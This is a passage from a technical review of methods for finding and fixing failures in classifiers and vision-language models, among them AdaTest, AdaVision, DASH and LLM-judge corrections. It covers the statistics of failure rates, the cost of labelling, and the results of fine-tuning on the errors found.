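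The person reads only the top of the list, accepts the valid tests and sorts them into a tree of topics and subtopics. The accepted tests then go into the next prompt. Ribeiro and Lundberg compare this to a random search in which the language model proposes each step and the person accepts or rejects it. GPT-3 can therefore write many bad tests without doing much harm, as long as some near the top are good.

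One session started with tests from CheckList, an older tool that generates sentences from templates. Those tests had revealed no failures of this kind in commercial models. In the first round, GPT-3 proposed "I am a racial minority", which Microsoft's sentiment classifier labelled negative. GPT-3 also proposed "I'm tired of being silenced" as a sentence that shouldn't be negative, but the person rejected that test because a negative label was reasonable. The valid tests went into new subtopics on race and immigration. The immigration subtopic had only borderline cases at first, but another round of proposals found clearer failures.

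The search often moves towards a failure through small changes in wording. One person accepted four negative sentences in turn. The classifier gave the first, "This is not good", no chance of being positive. Its confidence that the sentence was positive then rose to 0.28 for a complaint about a pizza, 0.60 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

A person writing tests by hand might have stopped after the first sentence and concluded that the model handled negation correctly. Tiny changes in wording can cause errors. The same classifier correctly labeled "I really liked this place" positive but labeled "I really like this place" neutral. In user studies, people found failures several times faster with AdaTest than with older tools.

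The topic tree is also useful for testing other models. When Ribeiro and Lundberg tested Google's classifier with the tree from Microsoft's, they found failures in most topics immediately. They found none in the immigration topic until one round of new proposals turned up "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier labelled negative. They also adapted the tree to translation software. When one system translated a sentence about a cake's delicious icing into Portuguese and back, the result described the cake's cherry instead.

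### Searching five billion photographs

AdaVision uses the same kind of loop for images but retrieves real pictures from the web. Gao and colleagues built it to search LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, using CLIP. A person types a topic such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves the images whose embeddings are closest to the topic's embedding. It then runs the tested model on these images. The person marks some of the model's answers as passes or failures, and any unsuitable images as off-topic.

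The next search uses both the words and the earlier failures. AdaVision picks up to three of the images that the person has marked, giving each a weight of $1 - ys$, where $s$ is the model's confidence and $y$ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. A failure at 90% confidence has a weight of 1.9 and a pass at 90% has a weight of 0.1, so AdaVision is 19 times as likely to pick the failure. It then blends the chosen images' embeddings in random proportions to get a single image query $q_i$ and combines this with the embedding of the topic's text, $q_t$:

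$$q = \frac{q_t \sin(\lambda\alpha) + q_i \sin\bigl((1-\lambda)\alpha\bigr)}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query consists only of the images when $\lambda$ is 0 and only of the text when $\lambda$ is 1. CLIP compares embeddings by their direction, so they can be treated as points on a sphere. The formula gives a point on the surface between them, whereas an ordinary average would fall inside the sphere. If the angle is 60° and $\lambda$ is one half, the formula multiplies each embedding by 0.577, and the query is 30° from both.

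If several of the missed stop signs have snow on them, the query moves towards snowy stop signs without anyone typing "snow". The person can then rename the topic to match. AdaVision drops near-duplicates and trains two small classifiers on the person's marks, one to move likely failures to the top of the list and one to move off-topic images to the bottom. Training takes less than a second, so AdaVision repeats it after every round.

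To measure how much this adaptation helps, Gao and colleagues retrieved 100 images for each of 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana", with and without it. Once the adaptive search had found a few failures, it found others much faster than a search using the text alone. In user studies, people found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive features as without them.

A second loop suggests new topics. AdaVision prompts GPT-3 to list, for example, unusual kinds of stop sign or conditions that would make one hard to see. It puts the answers into a second prompt along with the topics the person has already explored, placing those with the highest failure rates last. GPT-3 then proposes more topics similar to these, and the person chooses which to explore. Many suggestions may be useless, but they take little effort to ignore.

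People using the tool found that a large ImageNet classifier tended to label any picture of a kitchen countertop "microwave" and pictures of witches' hats "cauldron". It also labeled lemons next to tea "consommé". A test set probably wouldn't contain enough pictures of lemons beside tea to reveal this error.

### What these searches miss

The search can't find a bug that appears only in scenes the generator almost never produces. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in ImageNet's training data but which a generator would hardly ever draw when prompted for a lawnmower. Generators also produce some rare things far too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. If a classifier had trouble with blue crayfish, the search would find the bug easily but make it look much more important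 than it is.

The search may also stop at a weak explanation. After it linked errors on Persian cats to green backgrounds, the researchers tried cats walking in snow. The failure rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for green backgrounds, and the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often. The automatic search missed this bigger bug, probably because few of its starting pictures showed snow.

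Some failures are hard to put into words. A classifier labelled one generated image of a crayfish as a chainlink fence, and a person can see why at a glance. But Flamingo's caption only described the crayfish as orange, detailed and facing the camera, which wouldn't help anyone generate another image with the same problem. This is less of a problem for AdaVision because it can search with the failed images themselves, though a person still has to recognise what the results have in common to name the topic.

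Gao and colleagues report that retrieving images with CLIP's text search works less well as descriptions become more complex, especially when they contain asymmetric relations. For example, CLIP may not distinguish a bicycle behind a hedge from a hedge behind a bicycle. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well, but it is a poor source of medical scans or satellite images, which CLIP also represents less well. Image generators have much the same problem, and using one for X-rays may require training it on X-rays first.

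The image generator may also draw the wrong object. Imagen did this for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is three times the classifier's baseline failure rate on flies. Errors are more likely with longer descriptions. When the prompt described a lemon slice on the side of a salt shaker, one picture showed a lemon but no salt shaker. The classifier can't correctly identify an object that isn't in the picture, so a description that the generator draws incorrectly will look like a bug in the classifier. AdaVision avoids most such errors by letting a person mark an image as off-topic, and AdaTest has the same protection for invalid sentences.

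AdaTest is more likely to miss failures that don't resemble anything in its topic tree, because GPT-3 proposes new tests by imitating existing ones. A person can open an unrelated topic, but has to think of it first. None of these tools can show that a model has no more bugs, however long people run them.

### Newer searches for image and multimodal models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to vision-language models. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looks for one kind of failure, in which a model answers that an object is in a picture when it isn't. The method uses generated images only as search queries, so every failure it reports involves an image from the web.

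DASH starts with 50 text prompts per object, written by a language model to describe scenes that might fool the tested model. It can search with these prompts directly, or it can first use them to generate images and then adjust the generator's input $C$ to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid \text{image}(C)) \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid \text{image}(C))\bigr)$$

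The first term is small when the tested model answers "yes" to whether the object is present. The second is small when a separate object detector assigns high confidence to the object being absent. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to generate an image that contains the object.

DASH then retrieves 20 web images for each of the 50 queries and keeps those that fool the model but in which the detector doesn't find the object. For each of these, it retrieves 50 similar images to check whether the failure recurs, then clusters the ones that also fool the model. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images, though some images probably appear under more than one model.

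Image queries found failures that the text prompts had missed. When one model was used to detect dams, text queries led to four clusters of errors, mostly of waterfalls and water surfaces. Image queries led to ten, including cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. Few people would have thought to test for errors like these, so image queries are a clear improvement over searches that depend on describing the failure first.

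DASH needs no human labels, so its accuracy depends on the detector. When Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object by hand, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Both rates were higher in POPE, a common test of the same failure, where 25.5% of the images behind 137 apparent errors contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous. As with other clusters of errors, a cluster's size is a poor measure of how often the model fails on similar images. The results also depend on how the question is worded. One model answered "yes" to about 72% of the images on average across 11 wordings, but to only 31% when the question resembled those it had been trained on.

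*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) edits pictures instead of looking for new ones. This produces pairs of pictures that are meant to differ in only one respect, which give evidence that correlations can't. The user states a requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres in the same lane. The user also lists features that shouldn't matter, arranged in a tree from general (the vehicle's colour) to specific (green).

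SeFaR starts with 100 pictures on which the model meets the requirement and makes ten edited versions of each. A vision-language model describes how the failing versions differ from the originals, and the next round of edits focuses on those differences. The driving model broke the rule in 39.7% of pictures with a green vehicle ahead, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. It also had trouble with teal, a colour that was not in the tree.

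The model probably isn't failing just because the pictures were edited, since changing the background never made it break the same rule. An unstable model might fail after any edit, and the baseline failure rate can't reveal this because the originals are all pictures that the model handles correctly, which makes the rate zero by design. Some edits may have changed the situation itself. Automatic checks judged that 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the requirement's conditions, and the average failure rate was 16.3%, so invalid pictures could account for some of the failures. Mozumder and colleagues inspected the worst cases by eye and concluded that the checks had been too strict.

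The same method can test conditions that are missing from the data. For example, the available photographs from Mars rovers included no dust storms. When dust storms were edited into photographs, a model that finds big rocks missed the rocks in 2.4% of them. The effect is small, and someone had to think of testing dust storms. Nobody can be sure that the edited storms look like real ones photographed by a rover, either.

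A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because an edit may change what the right answer is. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) edits the image, the question or both, and uses a vision-language model as a judge. The judge first decides whether the original answer still holds, without seeing the tested model's answer, and then decides whether the tested model was wrong. It confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, so a search that counted every unexpected answer would report many failures that aren't real. Human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task.

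VLTest also checks whether a failure depends on both edits. It tests the model on the original image and question, on each edit alone, and on both edits together. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model answers correctly in the first three cases. The original image is also run through the editing software, with no edit made, because the software itself slightly alters colours and details. SeFaR has no such control.

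Even then, the effects of the two edits may simply add up. Suppose the model's preference for the right answer has a score of 3, and each edit alone lowers it to 1. Adding the two effects predicts a score of −1, which is a failure. If each edit alone lowered the score only to 2.5, the prediction would be 2, and a failure would mean that the edits interact. Among the combined failures for which Duan and colleagues could measure this, only 16.5% were interactions. In the rest, the effects of the edited image and the edited question added up, which suggests that fixing either weakness might prevent the failure.

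Another approach is to train a model to do the searching. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. Their questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions for the tested model. Leaving out scaling factors, the reward for a question is

$$(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}}) \times V \times (1 - C) \; - \; (1 - V)$$

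$V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if it isn't, and $C$ is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The two $\delta$ terms are larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph, and when few of those questions began with the same words. The questioner therefore earns the most by finding new kinds of failure.

The small model being tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got 32.2% of valid questions about 1,000 photographs wrong before the questioner was trained and 47.6% afterwards. The number of skills the questions covered also rose from 109 to 126. Some of the added difficulty came from convoluted wording, such as a question about a traffic light left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Few users would ask that, so failing it may matter little in practice. The automatic judge's verdicts on whether an answer was wrong matched people's only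 75% of the time.

Image generators have their own bugs, which limit any search that relies on these generators. *FailureAtlas* (2025) automatically explores text-to-image models and maps the prompts they get wrong.

### Why a search doesn't show how common a bug is

An adaptive search, which moves towards failures as it finds them, is a good way to find bugs, but the share of failures among its results can greatly overstate how often the model fails. Suppose 2% of the stop signs that a car passes have snow on them, and the car's detector misses 60% of those and 4% of the others, or about 5% overall. After finding a few failures, the search might draw 80% of its pictures from snowy signs. The detector would then miss the sign in about 49% of the search's pictures, nearly ten times its true failure rate.

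AdaVision retrieves the closest matches to a query, so most images have no chance of appearing, and no weighting can make up for the missing images. If it picked images at random with known probabilities instead, people could correct for its bias by giving less weight to the images that were more likely to be picked.

The questioner trained by Jain, Yang and colleagues shows how much the search method affects the failure rate. When they removed both rewards for variety, the share of valid questions that the tested model got wrong rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, although the model and the photographs were the same. The number of skills fell from 126 to 108. The questioner had learned to repeat a few kinds of question that usually worked, such as ones beginning "How many". This made the search worse despite the higher failure rate, because it found fewer different bugs.

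A fixed set of tests can make a model seem too reliable by missing many of its errors. On sentences built from CheckList's templates, a sentiment classifier had error rates of 4% for clearly positive sentences and 0% for negated positive ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that people using AdaTest then found many failures of the same classifier on the same topics. Neither result measures how often the classifier fails on real reviews, because the templates covered too few kinds of sentence and AdaTest looked for the sentences most likely to fail.

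Some searches set aside part of their effort for places where they haven't yet found failures. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a search for failures in a small vision-language model that draws images from each source $s$ with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1 - \epsilon)\,\hat{r}_s$$

where $|S|$ is the number of sources, $\hat{r}_s$ is the failure rate so far on source $s$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.35. The first term is the same for every source, so the search keeps returning even to sources where the model has made no mistakes. It eventually found kinds of failure that weren't on the researchers' initial list, including refusals to answer and gibberish arithmetic. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on one bug, but its results still over-represent failures.

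To estimate how much a bug matters in use, people need two separate measurements:

$$\text{share of inputs affected} = P(\text{description}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{description})$$

Testing the model on new examples that match the description gives an estimate of the failure rate. AdaVision's topics, for example, had an average failure rate of 28% on new photographs. Estimating how common such inputs are requires a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use. If witches on brooms make up one in 10,000 of the photographs users submit, a 28% failure rate on them affects about three photographs in 100,000. Snow on stop signs could affect far more images, but only a count from the cars' own cameras would show how many.

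## What it costs to verify errors by hand

A test set already has labels, but someone has to check new inputs before they can count towards a failure rate. A photograph from LAION-5B has a caption from the web, which may give only the name of a town, and a sentence that GPT-3 has just written has no label at all.

### What the checker has to decide

For each input, the checker has to decide whether it is valid (realistic and with a right answer), whether it fits the group's description, and whether the model's answer is wrong. A mistake on any of these distorts the failure rate. If a search for snowy stop signs returns a snow-covered billboard and the checker leaves it in, the detector appears to have missed another stop sign. In AdaVision, a person makes all three decisions at once by marking each image as pass, fail or off-topic. "Off-topic" covers both wrong search results and unrealistic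 images.

Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the rule, and Gao and colleagues gave their volunteers rules that made each decision quick. A detector passed if it boxed and named at least one of the fire hydrants in a picture. When checking captions, volunteers ignored wrong counts, colours, genders and ages. A pass or fail mark is quick to give partly because it contains so little information. If a detector misses a bicycle, a "fail" doesn't record where the bicycle is, so anyone who wants to train on that picture also has to draw a box around it.

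For text, the right answer can depend on who is checking. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 12 progressives and 12 conservatives to write political statements that they considered fit to post but that the Perspective API, a comment moderation tool, labelled toxic. Each person wrote some statements for their own side and some on behalf of the other. Other participants then judged whether they might post the statements written for their side. They accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared their politics. People checking errors on behalf of a group they don't belong to may therefore count many outputs as errors that the group would not.

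### How many labels it takes

If a model fails on a share $r$ of the inputs in a group, finding $k$ failures takes $k/r$ labels on average. The strong classifier that Gao and colleagues tested failed on 1.33% of generic photographs, so finding ten failures would take about 750 labels. It failed on 28.47% of the photographs in the AdaVision groups, so finding ten there would take about 35. At five seconds per label, 750 labels take about an hour and 35 take about three minutes. If half the search results are off-topic, the person labeling has to look at twice as many pictures.

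Confirming a bug is a different task from collecting failures, because the checker needs enough labels to tell the group's failure rate from the baseline. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline failure rate and $p_1$ is the group's true failure rate. The number 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a baseline of 10%, the formula gives:

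| True failure rate of the group | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 20 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 15% | 250 |
| 12% | 1,470 |

Confirming a bug with half the gap takes almost four times as many labels. The figures are also optimistic. With only 20 labels the approximation is rough, and an exact calculation gives a 76% rather than 80% chance of detecting the 30% group. The formula also assumes the baseline is known. If nobody has measured it, confirming the same group takes about 50 labels from the group and another 50 from the comparison set. The 5% limit applies to one group chosen in advance, so testing a long list of candidates requires a stricter test and more labels.

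Very rare failures may not appear in a sample at all. In one comparison in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 30 of 49 cases had no failures among 1,024 sampled answers each. This shows only that the failure rate in each of those cases is probably below about 0.3%.

### What people find in a short session

Search tools reduce the work of verifying errors by hand by showing people a higher share of inputs that the model fails on. To measure how much AdaVision helps, Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Each person tested a model in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, once with the full tool and once with a plain version that searched only by the words they typed. The order was random, and people tested a different category in each round so that they couldn't reuse what they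 had found.

People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the plain version. Of the 40 people, 28 found at least one bug (a topic with 8 or 10 failures) with the full tool, compared with 16 without it. Twelve found two or more bugs with the full tool, compared with one without it. The plain version was a fairly demanding comparison because it also showed the model's answers beside the search results. Still, 12 people with relevant training found no bug even with the full tool. Checking the 30 groups that Gao and colleagues later compared with Domino's took 1,500 labels on top of the original search.

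Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two studies of AdaTest. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here to complete sentences. They had eight minutes per task and used either AdaTest or CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. Someone found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

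The progressives and conservatives in the second study had no technical background. They first spent five minutes writing statements by hand in an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people try to fool a model. This version updated the model's answer at every keystroke. They then used AdaTest for ten minutes and found about ten times as many failures per minute. That figure is probably too high, because AdaTest always came second and participants may have improved with practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave AdaTest with at least a fourfold advantage.

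### Labelling the likely failures first

Much of the effort saved comes from not looking at inputs the model gets right. AdaVision ranks new pictures with small classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings of both the picture and the model's answer. It also shows a predicted pass or fail for each picture, so a person who has come to trust the predictions can skip the likely passes.

A simpler approach is to start with the answers the model is least sure of. *AutoNLU* (Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues, 2021) tested this at Facebook on a voice assistant, which turns requests such as "play my running playlist" into commands. Each request's uncertainty score was one minus the model's confidence in its interpretation. From about a million requests, the team took 10,000 at random and the 10,000 with the highest scores. The random sample contained 1,394 failed tasks, and the uncertain one contained 5,620.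 Finding ten failures would therefore take about 72 labels in the random sample and about 18 in the uncertain one.

An automatic measure identified these failures, and nobody checked them by hand. The measure counted a task as failed if the assistant didn't end by giving the user a response, for example because it gave an error message instead. It can therefore miss a misunderstood request that still got a response, and it can count a task as failed even though the assistant understood the request. Low confidence may also make an error message more likely, which would exaggerate the fourfold gain.

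Ranking by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. On 20,000 test requests with known answers, only 27% of the model's mistakes had an uncertainty above 0.5. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong on a whole group of requests, so someone who labels only uncertain answers might never see that bug.

Even hand labels need checking. Sethi and colleagues found that wrong labels were a surprisingly common cause of apparent bugs, partly because people also often find it hard to label the requests a model fails on. Their tool attributed six of the nine frequent bugs in an example list to conflicting labels. One was "go to home", which had one label in the training data and a different one in the new annotation.

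Active learning goes further by using the earlier labels to choose which example to label next. *Active Slice Discovery* (Zhang et al., November 2025) uses it to find which examples belong to a group, not which ones the model got wrong. A person labels whether each of a few online comments belongs to the group, and a small classifier is trained on those labels. The program then selects the comments with the least certain predictions for the person to label next. The classifier's inputs are internal representations from Llama 3.1, a language model.

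Zhang and colleagues report accuracy competitive with full labelling from 2% to 10% of the labels. In the best case, 250 labels out of 12,504 were enough to identify comments with "disagree" reactions with 85.8% accuracy. But this was the highest test accuracy the setup reached, and the neural network behind it needed careful tuning, which can itself use up labels. A simpler classifier barely improved on the same group with fewer than 1,000 labels, though a few hundred were enough for comments about women or Christians, which tend to contain recognisable words. High accuracy is also easier to reach for small groups, because if 15% of comments belong to a group, answering "no" every time is 85% accurate.

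### Measuring a rate from chosen examples

Labelling likely failures first overstates the failure rate, just as an adaptive search does. With a fixed set of inputs, though, the bias is easy to correct. Someone who has labelled the 100 top-ranked pictures out of 1,000 can label a random sample of the other 900 as well and weight the two results by the sizes of the two sets:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_j \pi_j \hat{r}_j$$

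Here $\pi_j$ is the share of all inputs in set $j$, and $\hat{r}_j$ is the failure rate among its labelled inputs. The ranking can be quite inaccurate without biasing the result, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample from each set.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They grouped the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and simulated labeling only 200 of them. When they divided the labels among the bands in proportion to size, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 percentage points. Plain random sampling would be off by about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence saves roughly a fifth of the labels. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, as much as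 a random sample of only 75 answers would give, because most of the labels went to small bands that hardly affect the total.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a similar saving. It assigns more labels to sets in which success is harder to predict, and needs 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) instead addresses the computing needed to choose which answers to label. Careful selection can reduce the labeling needed to collect failures several times over, but in these tests it reduced the labeling needed to measure a failure rate by only about 20%.

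### Pictures that come with a label

An image generator seems to remove the need for labels, since a picture made from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly" should show a fly. Wiles and colleagues used this to measure extremely rare errors. They generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to estimate how often a classifier mistook one for a snow leopard. Labelling those pictures by hand, at five seconds each, would take one person about six years of full-time work.

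A generated picture's label is right only if the generator draws what the prompt asks for. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 pictures, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% didn't show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. The 1.45% is the relevant figure because their search ignored confusions between closely related classes. It is higher than every overall failure rate they measured for cats, flies and crayfish, except those for flies on flowers and crayfish in nets.

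The 1.45% is an average over classes that vary a lot, and porcupines were wrong systematically. The generator's error rate on plain flies can't be much above the measured failure rate of 0.48%, because the classifier would have failed on nearly all pictures that showed something else. But any part of the 0.48% could still be the generator's fault. Checking ten pictures per class can't settle this, since a class with no errors among ten pictures could have an error rate as high as 26%. Similarly, the classifier's usual mistake on plain Persian cats was "lynx", and the count alone doesn't show whether the classifier misread a cat or the generator drew a lynx.

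Labelling a modest number of pictures would resolve most of this. A picture that passes almost certainly shows the right object, so a person only needs to check a random sample of the failures and multiply the measured failure rate by the share of the sample that is genuine. For flies, a person would check about 115 failures on flowers and perhaps 100 of the several thousand without flowers, instead of 1.4 million pictures. The sample should cover both prompts, because the generator may make more mistakes on the longer one.

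### Letting another model judge

Generators can't label inputs that already exist, such as requests from users. For these, developers often have a second model judge the answers. The judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some failures and flags some correct answers as failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a simple equation for the effect:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true rate}$$

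A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. For example, a judge that flags 90% of failures and 5% of correct answers has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of flagged answers that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33% | 6.1% | 20% |
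| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 28.47% | 29.2% | 88% |
| 60% | 56% | 96% |

The judge's estimated failure rate is nearly right for the AdaVision groups but more than four times the true rate for generic photographs. Its estimates would therefore put the groups' failure rate at about five times that of generic photographs, when the true ratio is 21. When failures are rare, most of the answers the judge flags are correct, so a developer who fine-tunes on all of them would be training mostly on false alarms.

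Solving the equation for the true rate corrects the measured rate, but someone must first estimate the judge's two error rates from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. It overstated failure rates below 25% and understated those above. With 1,000 judged answers, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy at all but a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals, which used 200 human labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

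The obvious alternative is to spend the human labels on the model's answers directly and do without the judge. Even with unlimited free judgements, Lee and colleagues show that the judge gives a more precise estimate only if

$$f(1-f) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

where $f$ is the failure rate and $q$ is the judge's accuracy, assumed equal on right and wrong answers. At a failure rate of 50%, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time. The requirement rises to 93% at a failure rate of 10% and to almost 99% at 1.33%. Judges are thus least useful for measuring rare failures, which are the ones that take the most human labels. None of seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two answers. One did meet it on an easier benchmark.

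Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct checking, and on MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none did. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right almost as often.

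The judge also costs money to run, so it saves money only if a human label costs more than some threshold. Choi and colleagues calculate that this threshold ranges from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six favourable pairings. These figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate the judge, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

An LLM judge seems more worthwhile when developers test many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that they can reuse one set of human labels for every new model, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a judge.

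Assuming that the judge's error rates are the same across groups is risky for bugs, because the judge may have the same bug as the tested model. Suppose a detector misses 60% of snowy stop signs, and the judge catches 90% of misses on ordinary signs but only 50% on snowy ones, with a 5% false alarm rate on both. The judge's estimate of the failure rate on snowy signs would be 32%. Correcting it with error rates from ordinary signs would still give 32%, about half the true rate. Avoiding this mistake requires human labels from inside the group. If the bug is large, a few dozen of those labels are enough to confirm it directly, and the judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should check first.

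## Whether fine-tuning on the errors removes the bug

After finding a bug and confirming it on fresh examples, people can fine-tune the model on the inputs it gets wrong. A large network can memorise a few hundred pictures, so its answers on those inputs nearly always improve, but that improvement alone doesn't show that the bug is gone.

### What counts as fixed

Fine-tuning has fixed a bug only if the model improves on held-out examples of the group, which nobody used to find or fix the bug. Ideally, some of these examples come from a different source. Photographs from one web collection may be cropped or lit in similar ways, and a model can adapt to those similarities without getting better at recognising signs in snow.

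The improvement also has to be larger than the same amount of untargeted data would give. Suppose a detector finds 40% of snowy stop signs, and 80% after fine-tuning on 100 photographs of them. If 100 ordinary photographs of stop signs would have raised the figure to 75%, choosing snowy ones added only 5 of the 40 points. This can easily happen because fine-tuning on pictures of any class tends to make a classifier predict that class more often, which by itself corrects some of its misses.

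A repair can meet these conditions and still leave a smaller bug. The bug is gone only when the group's failure rate is close to the comparison set's.

### The AdaVision experiment

Gao and colleagues ran a test that meets most of these conditions. They used the large classifier ViT-H/14 and the 30 groups that people had found with AdaVision, such as bananas on kitchen countertops and witches flying on brooms. There were five groups for each of the six ImageNet classes used in the comparison with Domino.

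They fine-tuned the classifier on 20 photographs from each group, 600 in total. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 photographs of the same six classes, retrieved from the same collection (LAION-5B) with generic queries like "an image of lemon". They ran each fine-tuning with three random seeds and averaged the results. For each group, the main test used 50 held-out photographs from LAION-5B and another 50 from Google's image search, with near-copies of the training photographs removed.

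| Test photographs | Accuracy before | After 600 generic photographs | After 600 photographs from the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 groups, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 groups, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failing groups in the same classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
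| Five outside test sets, the six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five outside test sets, all classes | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

Accuracy on the groups rose by 18.6 points on photographs from LAION-5B. Fine-tuning on the generic photographs alone produced 9.9 of those points, so about half of the gain didn't depend on finding any bugs, and the other 8.7 came from targeting them.

The benefit of targeting was almost as large on the Google photographs, at 7.7 points, so it doesn't seem to depend much on where the pictures came from. The generic photographs added 6.2 points on the Google photographs instead of 9.9, which suggests that part of their effect was to adapt the model to LAION-5B.

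The model failed on 27.4% of the groups' LAION-5B photographs before fine-tuning, 17.5% after fine-tuning on generic photographs and 8.8% after fine-tuning on the groups. Training on the groups therefore left about half as many failures as training on generic photographs. But the original model had failed on only 1.33% of generic photographs. If the scoring was the same, the groups' failure rate after targeted training was still more than six times as high, although the gap had shrunk from 26 percentage points to about 7.5.

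The repair greatly reduced the bugs but didn't entirely remove them. The results are averages over 30 groups, so some bugs may have disappeared while others barely changed.

### Gains on groups nobody tried to fix

Gao and colleagues also tested 12 failing groups, two per class, that they had left out of the training. These included curling brooms on ice, lemons with smiley faces drawn on them, and Crocs. Accuracy on these groups rose by 13.7 points, less than the gain on the repaired groups.

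Once the effect of generic data is subtracted, targeting helped the untreated groups about as much as the targeted ones. Generic photographs added only 4.6 points on the 12 untreated groups, which leaves 9.1 points for targeting, compared with 8.7 points on the targeted groups. However, the targeted groups had less room to improve, and targeting removed half of their remaining failures, compared with about a quarter in the untreated groups. The figures for the untreated groups are also less precise, since there were only 12 of them and the results varied more between seeds.

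Even so, the fine-tuning probably worked partly by teaching the model to recognise unusual pictures of these six classes in general. This helps anyone who wants a better classifier, but it weakens the evidence that each description identified a specific cause. A stricter test would compare fine-tuning on photographs from the group with fine-tuning on the same number of failures from other groups in the same class. If the two worked equally well, people could collect any hard pictures of lemons without having to describe them correctly.

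Results on the outside test sets were similar. For the six classes, generic photographs raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.1%, about two thirds of the gain from targeted ones, which raised it to 84.0%. Targeting helped most on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong (76.8% with targeted photographs, 71.2% with generic ones), and on ImageNet-R, which consists of artworks, toys and similar depictions (93.9% and 90.5%). The benefit on ImageNet-R makes sense because the repaired groups included toy bananas and lemon clipart. On ImageNet's own pictures of the six classes, generic photographs did as well as targeted ones (93.1% with generic photographs, 92.9% with targeted ones).

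### What happened to everything else

The unchanged accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that the repair did not harm individual classes. If the repaired model could no longer recognise consommé at all, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points.

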